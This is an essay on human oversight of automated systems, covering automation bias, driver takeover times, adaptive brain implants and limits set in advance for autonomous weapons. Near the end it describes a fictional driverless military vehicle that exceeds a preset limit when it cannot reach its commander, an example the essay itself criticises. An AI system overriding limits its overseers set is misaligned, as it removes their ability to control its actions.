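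In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, David Kaber and Endsley (1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times for a minute each. While it worked, students eliminated the most boxes when they chose what to do and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise the strategy. But according to Endsley's presentation, people recovered most slowly from a failure if they had been able to queue tasks for the computer in advance. This suggests that an arrangement that helps in normal operation can leave people poorly prepared for a failure.

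The results of a single experiment of this kind depend heavily on its task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 article about another thirty-person test of these divisions, even reports higher situation awareness when the selection among options was automated. In 2014, researchers therefore pooled 18 experiments, ranked the conditions in each from least to most automated, and calculated rank correlations between automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means that the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

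| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure comes from only two experiments. The trade-off is reasonably well supported, but there is little evidence for the proposed boundary at the point where the machine starts selecting actions, although it is a plausible design rule.

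A test of simulated weapon systems supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear plants, doubt that such results predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers cannot deduce how an operating crew will behave from averages over laboratory tasks. Of the 18 pooled experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts. In a 2020 article, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the trade-off did not appear in realistic simulations with professional operators. This is a good reason to test the actual crew on the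 actual system, but it does not show that the crew will perform well.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley named the broader problem the *automation conundrum*: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over when necessary.

Suppose a driver spends 300 hours a year on motorways. If the car makes a dangerous error every ten hours, the driver has to correct it about 30 times a year and soon learns to watch the road. If the car makes one every 10,000 hours, the driver will face an error about once every 33 years. Even if the driver misses 5 per cent of the errors in the first car and 80 per cent in the second, the second car is about 60 times safer, because its errors are so much rarer.

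The conundrum therefore undermines safety calculations that multiply the machine's small chance of failing by the operator's small chance of missing the failure, because operators are more likely to miss a failure when the machine rarely fails. It doesn't justify making machines less reliable. The dangerous period in a car's development is when it works well enough that its driver stops checking it, but still fails often enough to need checks.

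### Why an average takeover time misleads

A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the machine to the operator during operation. In partially automated driving, the driver must supervise throughout and may have to take over without any request. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover. The driver then has more to catch up on, but gets a warning. A *silent failure* is an error that comes with no warning, so the driver has to notice it from the road alone.

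In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of takeover times in 129 studies. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but averages for experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster in urgent situations and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A short average in an emergency therefore partly reflects how little time the experimenters allowed, and is weak evidence that drivers had enough time to understand the situation.

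The range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds also understates the differences between drivers, because each figure in it is an average. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control in a motorway simulator when there was no emergency. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. When they had been reading a magazine, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and almost 800 metres in 26.

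If a car gave drivers only the median takeover time, half of them would respond too late. The mean is hardly better, since a few very slow drivers raise it but would still be too late. The designer has to decide what share of takeovers may fail, then look at the slowest times for the relevant kind of driver, task and warning. If no practical warning is long enough for the slowest one in a hundred, the car needs a way to stop safely by itself. Even the slowest measured times may be too short, because timing usually stops when the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, which a startled person can do before understanding the situation.

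Evidence about drivers' attention during partial automation remains mixed. In the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies find a poor level of workload under partial automation, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings also differ on whether drivers look away from the road more.

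Drivers' choices may explain some of the disagreement. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), an earlier review, reports that automation can improve situation awareness if drivers are motivated or instructed to look for objects around them, but that situation awareness becomes worse than in manual driving if they turn to other tasks. Experiments in which participants are told to watch the road therefore measure how well drivers can supervise the automation, which may be better than how well they supervise it in everyday driving.

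### Approving what the machine proposes

An operator who must approve every action does more than watch, but can still add very little. One reason is the automation bias that the ICRC warned about. People may overlook a problem because the machine has not reported it, or follow a recommendation that their own instruments contradict. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that occasionally missed an event. On the events the aid missed, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had never had it.

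On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and its operators fired in what they believed was self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

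The minute was of little use without independent evidence. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from around the world, although Iraq posed a narrower threat. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the operators lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, and their training had emphasised recognising threats over false alarms. It would be unfair to blame automation bias alone, because almost everything the operators could see supported the system's identification.

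Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny rate of misclassification threatened friendly crews. The board wanted operators to have more oversight of the system's major actions.

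More recent disputes concern how long people spend on each approval. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the military knew about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

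The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of the individual reviews. If the officers' account is accurate, what they checked was as serious a problem as how briefly they checked it, because confirming that a target was male could not reveal whether he had been misidentified.

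A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 Russian military assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which to attack, and Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgment. The article raises the concern that exhausted reviewers will start to approve the results without checking them.

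At that rate a new target arrives every 50 seconds, day and night. Whether anyone can assess it properly depends on staffing. If a proper review takes five minutes, 12,000 targets need 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. At 20 seconds per target, two people could get through them all. A large volume of targets is a reason to ask how many reviewers there are, what they can check and how often they reject a target, but it does not by itself show that the review is a formality.

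### Training, rotation and driver monitoring

Training can reduce overtrust. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees experience failures of an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. These trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail, but the experience did not eliminate overtrust.

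Bainbridge had already pointed out that this approach is limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers have to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, giving them a simulator. A more reliable system gives operators less practice on the job, so its owner has to spend more on training.

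Rotating operators counters fatigue. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. But a fresh operator doesn't know what the process has been doing. If each newcomer needs 15 minutes to catch up before a half-hour watch, every hour of watching takes an hour and a half of staff time. A control room may accept this, but someone driving alone has nobody to hand over to.

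Driver monitoring is more practical in a car. Sensors in the steering wheel can check for the driver's hands, and a camera can check the eyes. A camera could detect a driver looking at a phone, as the operator of an Uber test car did before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within seconds. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. The drivers also learned that nudging the wheel satisfied the system, and they did more things other than driving between warnings.

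Better attention sensors would still miss some drivers who will fail to take over. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for half an hour, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag, and 21 drivers hit it. All 21 had seen it, and a monitoring system would have recorded them as attentive, but several said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it.

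## Deciding what the machine may do without asking

Some drivers on Volvo's test track expected the car to deal with the obstacle, although its designers had left that to the driver. To avoid such misunderstandings, a designer has to decide for each action on the list whether the machine may perform it by itself, must wait for the operator or should only give a warning. The operator also needs to know what the designer decided.

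### The reflex rule

In *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023) propose a rule for machines that act on a person's behalf, such as artificial limbs, powered wheelchairs, surgical robots and semi-autonomous cars. They want these machines to feel like tools, so that users can focus on the task rather than the machine. But the user's commands often contain too little information to fully control the machine. A joystick that moves in two directions may have to control a robot arm that moves in seven, so the machine has to work out part of the movement itself.

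Guptasarma and Kennedy call a machine transparent if information passes through it undistorted in both directions. The user can make their intention clear to the machine and predict its response, and can also perceive the surroundings through it. Their rule of conditional transparency describes when a designer may give up some of this. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. If the user has both the information and the time to respond, the machine does only what the user directs.
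2. If the user has time but lacks information, the machine supplies it and makes the safe action easy to take. Blind-spot warnings in cars work this way.
3. If the user has no time, the machine may act by itself, on the presumption that the user would approve on reflection.
4. If the user could do a routine task but does not want to attend to it, the machine may do it, as long as the user can take over at will.

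In its general form, the rule lets the machine act if the user lacks either information or time. The second step, which comes from what Guptasarma and Kennedy say about warnings, restricts the rule. Without it, a designer could justify almost any automatic action by keeping the user uninformed.

The third step treats the machine's action as a reflex. People who touch a hot pan pull their hand away before deciding to, and do not feel that someone else has taken control of their arm. The fourth step resembles a learned skill such as tying shoelaces, which people do without thinking but can do deliberately if the lace snags.

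In the Volvo experiment, the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle. This suggests that Guptasarma and Kennedy conclude too quickly that a fully transparent machine transfers moral responsibility to its user. Designers should therefore treat a user's false belief about what the machine will do as missing information, and measure whether users respond in time instead of assuming that they will.

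### Brakes, scalpels, wheelchairs and hands

Emergency braking is the clearest case for letting a machine act without asking. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If a cyclist appears 20 metres ahead, the driver has 0.6 seconds to react, too little for most people. At 40 metres the driver has 2 seconds, enough for an attentive driver but perhaps not for a distracted one. The car can leave the decision to the driver until slightly more than 12 metres remain, then brake.

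A car could also brake earlier for drivers who are likely to react late. Guptasarma and Kennedy cite a 2017 study of near-collisions with cyclists, in which drivers' reaction times depended on their vigilance, which in turn depended on the direction the bicycle came from. The researchers proposed adapting the timing of the automatic brake accordingly.

Some surgical robots correct for hand tremor throughout an operation without asking the surgeon. A healthy hand trembles roughly ten times a second, too fast for the surgeon to cancel each movement deliberately. The robot filters out these rapid movements and passes on the slower, intended ones. The surgeon still decides where to cut, and hardly any surgeon would want the robot to reproduce the tremor.

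A powered wheelchair is more difficult because its user usually has time to steer. Some chairs blend the user's command with one from software that detects obstacles:

movement = (1 − *a*) × user's command + *a* × machine's command

Here *a* is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. If the user steers 10 degrees left in a doorway and the machine steers 2 degrees right, the chair turns 7 degrees left when *a* is 0.25 and 1 degree left when *a* is 0.75. In the 2013 wheelchair system that Guptasarma and Kennedy describe, the user's share varies, which makes it easier to avoid obstacles and get through doorways. Their rule implies that *a* should be zero in open space and rise only when the user can no longer correct the course in time.

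Blending can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the software proposed. If the user steers 20 degrees left to pass a pillar and the software steers 20 degrees right, an equal blend sends the chair straight into it. The software should instead steer to the user's side of the pillar or stop the chair.

The fingers of an artificial hand can adjust their grip by reflex to keep hold of a cup. Routine movements can also be automated. In a 2019 experiment that Guptasarma and Kennedy cite, researchers automated one artificial hand during two-handed tasks, but the wearer could always switch back to controlling it with muscle signals. For movements that might hurt somebody, Guptasarma and Kennedy suggest requiring a stronger signal from the wearer. An arm that normally moves when the muscle signal reaches 10 per cent of its maximum might require 30 per cent to move towards a bystander's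 face. An accidental twitch would then have no effect, but the wearer could still wipe a child's mouth.

### Four functions to automate separately

The rule concerns when a machine may act. An older scheme helps designers decide which parts of a task to give the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

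| Machine | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot warning | machine | machine | person | person |
| Emergency brake | machine | machine | machine | machine |
| Tremor correction | both | both | person | machine |
| Blending wheelchair | both | both | both | machine |
| Hand that chooses its grip | both | machine | both | machine |

The two schemes fit together fairly well. If the user lacks information, the designer should automate the first two functions. Automating the decision too is justified only if the user lacks time or the task is routine.

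Parasuraman and colleagues also consider how automation affects the operator, which the reflex rule leaves out. They would judge a design first by whether it changes the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. For example, automatic parking passes the fourth step of the rule if the driver can take over, but after several years of using it, the driver may no longer park well enough for taking over to help much.

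The ten-point scale of automation for decisions and actions goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without permission. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the computer reports the action afterwards: always at level 7, if the person asks at level 8, and if the program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 the computer ignores the person altogether.

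### Whose consent, and to what?

A car should brake to avoid hitting a cyclist even if the driver wants to hit them, because the cyclist's interest in staying alive justifies braking without the driver's consent. Emergency braking therefore doesn't depend on the presumption that the driver wants to avoid the collision, though this is nearly always true. The tracking condition may also require a system to respond to the reasons of people other than its operator. Presumed consent is needed mainly for reflexes that protect or help the user, such as a firmer grip on a cup.

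Presumed consent also depends on whether the machine has read the situation correctly. A driver who would approve of braking for a cyclist would not approve of braking hard on a motorway because of a shadow. Pilots might have wanted MCAS to push the nose down when it was dangerously high, but the crew of Lion Air 610 would never have approved of what it did because of a faulty sensor. A designer who relies on presumed consent has to account for false alarms, since they affect the user too.

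Users sometimes want to do things that a designer would not expect. A wheelchair user may want to push a door open with the footrest, which obstacle-avoidance software would treat as a collision. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system activates at almost the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, and the pilot can override it, so it rarely interferes with intentional low flying.

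According to Guptasarma and Kennedy, studies of powered wheelchairs and robot arms have found that people differ widely in how much automation they want. The average user's preference is therefore a poor basis for presuming anybody's consent, particularly with a device that someone wears all day. If users can adjust a reflex beforehand, those who do so have actually consented to it. Many people never change the setting, so the designer still has to choose a sensible default.

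Users should have less freedom to switch off reflexes that protect others. UN Regulation 152, which many countries apply to emergency braking in new cars, is a reasonable compromise. It requires the system to let the driver interrupt the braking, and if the car has an off switch, the system must come back on the next time the car is started.

### The feeling of being in control

Even a reflex that the user approves of may feel like somebody else's action. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Asking people about it is unreliable, so researchers also use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*. The interval between an action and its effect seems shorter to people when they act deliberately than when a similar movement is involuntary, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

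*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this measure to study an autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. In the first condition, when another aircraft blocked its path, the participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In the second the computer chose the heading, in the third it also entered it, and in the fourth it also engaged it, signalling this with a light and a sound.

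A message then reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command, and the participants estimated the delay. They also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. As automation increased, their estimates got longer and their ratings fell. Within each person, longer estimates went with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84).

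The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on four conditions per person and both measures changed steadily from one condition to the next. The fully automatic condition is also hard to compare with the others, since participants timed the delay from a signal instead of their own keypress. The most useful comparison is between the conditions that ended with the same keypress, where participants felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre when the computer had prepared it. This is some evidence that operators who only approve a machine's proposals will not feel that those proposals are their own.

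Berberian and colleagues did not test whether a stronger feeling of control makes people better at controlling the aircraft, a question they left to later research. They also found no significant effect of automation at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about reflexes that act within a fraction of a second, such as an artificial hand tightening its grip on a slipping cup. It is more relevant to slower machines that act on a person's behalf throughout the day.

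### A brain implant that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. A conventional stimulator keeps the same settings until a doctor or the patient changes them. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (2018) points out that this method relies on the patient's judgement of how well it works. Adaptive stimulation uses signals from the brain instead, so the device can respond without waiting for the patient to notice anything.

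The usual signal is beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to be stronger when the patient's movements are slow and stiff. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using it. The fast mode has one threshold, typically halfway up the patient's range of beta activity, and responds to bursts longer than half a second. The slow mode has two thresholds, about 20 and 80 per cent of the way up. It raises stimulation when beta activity is above the upper threshold and lowers it when beta activity is below the lower one, updating every 2.5 to 5 minutes as the effects of medication come and go.

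The European Union and the United Kingdom approved an adaptive stimulation system by Medtronic (2025) in January 2025, and the United States followed in February. Medtronic advertises that the system minimises the need for patients to adjust the stimulation by hand. In July 2026 Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced European certification of the latest version of its adaptive system, which remains experimental in the United States. Researchers are also trying much faster adjustments. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking* describes a trial in which the stimulation changes within a second, in time with the patient's steps. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* reports that the trial has five participants.

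The fast mode fits the reflex rule because nobody could approve a response to a half-second burst in time. The slow mode does not fit, since a few minutes is long enough to ask. The wearer cannot feel beta activity, so under the second step of the rule the device would report it and let the wearer decide. This would happen between 288 and 576 times a day, which hardly anyone would want. The slow mode is acceptable only as a routine task, which means the wearer must be able to return to constant stimulation at will.

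The main trial of Medtronic's system, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that wearers' preferences are hard to predict. It enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation and measured, among other things, how many hours a day they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. By this measure, the slow mode was better than constant stimulation for 22 people and worse for 13, while the fast mode was better for 13 and worse for 16. But according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, patients were nearly as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them fewer good hours as one that gave them more.

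A device that maximised good hours would therefore go against many of its wearers' choices. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients may value stability, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater sense of control. Another explanation is that patients expected the new mode to be better, because they knew when they were comparing it with the old one. The results leave out the third of participants who could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or whose brain signals were too poor.

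Smaller studies have the same weakness. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) compared two weeks of each kind of stimulation in eight patients at home. Well-being improved on average, but clearly in only three patients, and six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, three of four patients preferred adaptive stimulation, while the fourth went back to constant stimulation because it controlled tremor better. Beta activity is a poor guide to tremor, so the device was responding to the wrong signal for that patient.

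Better evidence may come from the ADVENT trial, in which a surgeon implanted the first device on 21 September 2026. Newronika plans to enrol 104 people, who will try both kinds of stimulation in random order. Neither they nor the clinicians assessing them will know which kind is active. The design depends on not telling wearers about adjustments, since any message would reveal which kind they are receiving.

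Outside a trial, patients should perhaps be told about adjustments because they may otherwise feel a computer is running their brain. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, starts from the theory that announcing what a system will do next can restore an operator's sense of control. Such announcements may help someone using an autopilot, but several hundred a day would keep reminding patients of an illness the implant is supposed to let them forget. Parkinson's symptoms also respond to expectations, so a message that stimulation has dropped could make a patient feel worse.

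Patients may not want so much involvement either. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. Their wish to control the stimulator declined while their sense of control over their lives grew. The study did not involve adaptive devices, but it suggests that patients value control over the stimulator mostly as a means to control over their lives.

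*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) defends delegating such decisions on philosophical grounds. Richter distinguishes operational autonomy (carrying out an action), strategic autonomy (weighing up options) and moral autonomy (answering for what one does), and argues that people can hand some operational and strategic autonomy to a device without losing moral autonomy. He also discusses a dispute about implants that stop epileptic seizures. Frederic Gilbert considers implants that work without the patient's consent to each activation, whereas Philipp Kellmeyer wants to keep the patient in the loop. A seizure leaves little time to ask the patient, but the device could still keep a record for later.

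For adjustments that affect only movement, level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale seems about right, so the wearer can look up what the device has done but receives no message each time. The device should, however, report any fault it can detect. Movement or the heartbeat can contaminate the brain signal and cause the device to raise or lower the stimulation wrongly, and a wearer who does not know this may blame the disease or the medication. Before switching on the adaptive mode, doctors should explain that some faults will go undetected.

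Implants that regulate mood need stricter rules. One interviewed researcher imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", and contrasted this with mood, which is much closer to a person's sense of self. Someone about to quit a job would have good reason to want to know that the stimulation had increased that morning. Presuming consent is also harder to justify, because the stimulation may change the patient's judgement.

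Dutch doctors faced this problem with a conventional stimulator in a case published in 2004. A man with Parkinson's disease was bedridden without stimulation, but the stimulation that let him move also made him manic. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when he was of sound mind, and he decided to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. If a device adjusts mood by itself, patient and doctors need to agree in advance which settings the patient must be on for his or her choice to count.

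## Setting limits before the system acts

The Dutch patient made his choice while he was of sound mind, knowing that the stimulator would later affect his judgement. People can do something similar with a machine that will act too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise. They can decide beforehand what it may act on, where, for how long and how many times, what must make it stop, and who may change these limits. The machine has to keep within the limits by itself, because nobody will be able to enforce them while it acts.

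### Six kinds of limit

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, lists four of these limits: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The conditions for stopping and the authority to change the limits matter just as much.

A limit on targets has to refer to something the machine can measure. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An order to attack only tanks would achieve little, because in practice the weapon attacks heavy vehicles with powerful engines. Its users can require several sensors to agree, or upload a list of markings that rule out an attack. Stricter criteria can make the weapon miss real targets,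 though. Tanks hardly shake soft ground, so a weapon that always needs a vibration signal would miss them there.

Limits on where and when the weapon operates can make up for its poor ability to recognize targets. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers have probably gone home. They can also program it to switch off an hour after launch. Physical limits, such as a range too short to reach the nearest city, are the most dependable because they hold even if the software fails.

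Capping the number of actions a system can take limits the damage from a mistake, even one nobody foresaw. A weapon with two warheads can make at most two wrong attacks, even if its criteria for recognizing a tank are completely wrong. Where actions differ in size, the designer should limit the total instead, such as the value of the shares a trading program may hold.

The machine must be able to detect the conditions for stopping, such as lost contact, conflicting sensor readings or a boundary it is about to cross. The designer also has to decide what stopping involves. A delivery robot can stand still on the pavement, but a drone has to land somewhere, and when a trading program stops sending orders, its operator still holds everything it has bought.

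A limit may need to change while the machine is running. It makes sense to let any supervisor tighten a limit or stop the machine, but to let only the person who authorised the operation loosen one. Otherwise an operator under pressure can remove a limit just when it starts to matter. The machine should not be able to loosen its own limits either. Wood's argument excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, because their users would no longer control the program they had started.

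### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive records such limits and makes someone answerable for them. It covers a period in which nobody can reach the machine or react quickly enough to intervene. Devitt says it might include the machine's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, and the records the machine must keep for a later review. The directive should also separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

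The slowed-down rehearsal would take a team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts a long time. Suppose a program defending a computer network makes 200 decisions in ten seconds. If the team spends a minute on each, reviewing a single run takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The team could study only a few runs this closely, so it would need a way to pick the revealing ones. For swarms, Devitt suggests testing at full speed under many different risks and then showing people the range of results.

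The rehearsal should also cover what the machine will not do. Devitt imagines an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat with Australian citizens on board. The vessel could help them, but only by giving away its position. If the directive doesn't mention such cases, the vessel will sail on, and the commander will be responsible for an omission that nobody considered.

Devitt compares the commander's signature to a patient's consent, which doctors cannot rely on if they gave the patient misleading information. Similarly, a commander who has heard only some of the facts is not fully responsible for the directive, so the commander who signs must know the machine intimately. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders could rely on a summary while accepting ultimate responsibility. This risks separating knowledge from responsibility, which the tracing condition is supposed to prevent, so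 the signing commander would have to remain answerable too.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't discuss every combination of disease and treatment. She replies that machines are easier to limit than people and will not depart from an agreed plan. But a machine that follows its plan exactly can still do harm if the plan no longer fits the situation. Setting limits in advance is most convincing for narrow tasks, such as Devitt's less controversial examples of robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and programs that defend computer networks.

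### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take up Devitt's phrase but give the machine more discretion. They propose the term "meaningful human command" for military robots in place of "meaningful human control", by which they mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that such control sacrifices much of the benefit of autonomy and depends on a radio link that an enemy can disrupt. Their alternative comes from mission command, a practice that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose.

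They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route from the three the vehicle offers, and tells it to put concealment before speed. It must report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message later arrives.

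Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative a commander would expect from a good human subordinate. The decision is hard to fault here, since waiting might have killed the soldier. But the vehicle stopped treating the 5 per cent as a limit once it could not reach anybody, and people set limits in advance for that situation. The commander could have avoided the ambiguity by giving two figures: above 5 per cent the vehicle would have to ask permission, and above 15 per cent, say, it could not go on even if nobody answered. A weapon should normally hold its fire if nobody answers.

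This criticism of meaningful human control also depends on a narrow definition of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require direct oversight, so a commander who understands the machine and sets suitable limits could also meet their conditions. Calling this "command" is useful if it reminds people that the important decisions come before the operation, but the new name does not improve the limits.

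### Wood's case for control without supervision

Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or recall it after launch. He objects to Article 36's demand for control over each attack. In his view, this demand amounts to a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons and would also rule out missile defences that have to fire without waiting for a person.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks control depends on the policy loop. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and sends in an anti-tank weapon at night, knowing its weaknesses. Each armoured vehicle it destroys is one the soldier decided to destroy, so Wood calls the weapon a *will-extending* system. If it hits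 a bulldozer instead, the soldier took that risk knowingly, like someone who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting.

Wood contrasts this with *will-offloading* systems, to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. That person may simply defer to the software, and so may have less control than a soldier who launches a weapon that cannot be called back. Research on automation bias supports Wood's view, though he accepts that better design and training can help. His distinction is a good reason to stop judging control by whether a person makes the final decision.

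Part of the argument, however, defines control too loosely. Wood writes that people who fire blindly into the air have meaningful control over their weapon and are merely using it negligently. But he also requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and somebody firing blindly hardly meets that standard. His thermostat example has a similar problem. He sets his office thermostat, forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and must not get cold, and concludes that the thermostat is under his control even though it doesn't respond to this moral reason. The example shows that he is to blame for the cold room, but not that the temperature responds to the relevant reasons, as the tracking condition requires. This difference matters for weapons because having somebody to blame does not make up for hitting the wrong target.

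The demand for foresight is the stronger part of Wood's view and the part his critics dispute most. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. How much they know depends largely on the limits they set. Wood's soldier knows the map square, the hour and the kind of vehicle, but a soldier who releases the same weapon over a whole province for a week knows very little.

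### When circumstances change after launch

One could object that the soldier knows only what the square was like before the launch. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody fully controls outcomes. He accepts that longer delays and distances require more extensive precautions. Tight limits on place and time should help, because less can change in a small area during a short period.

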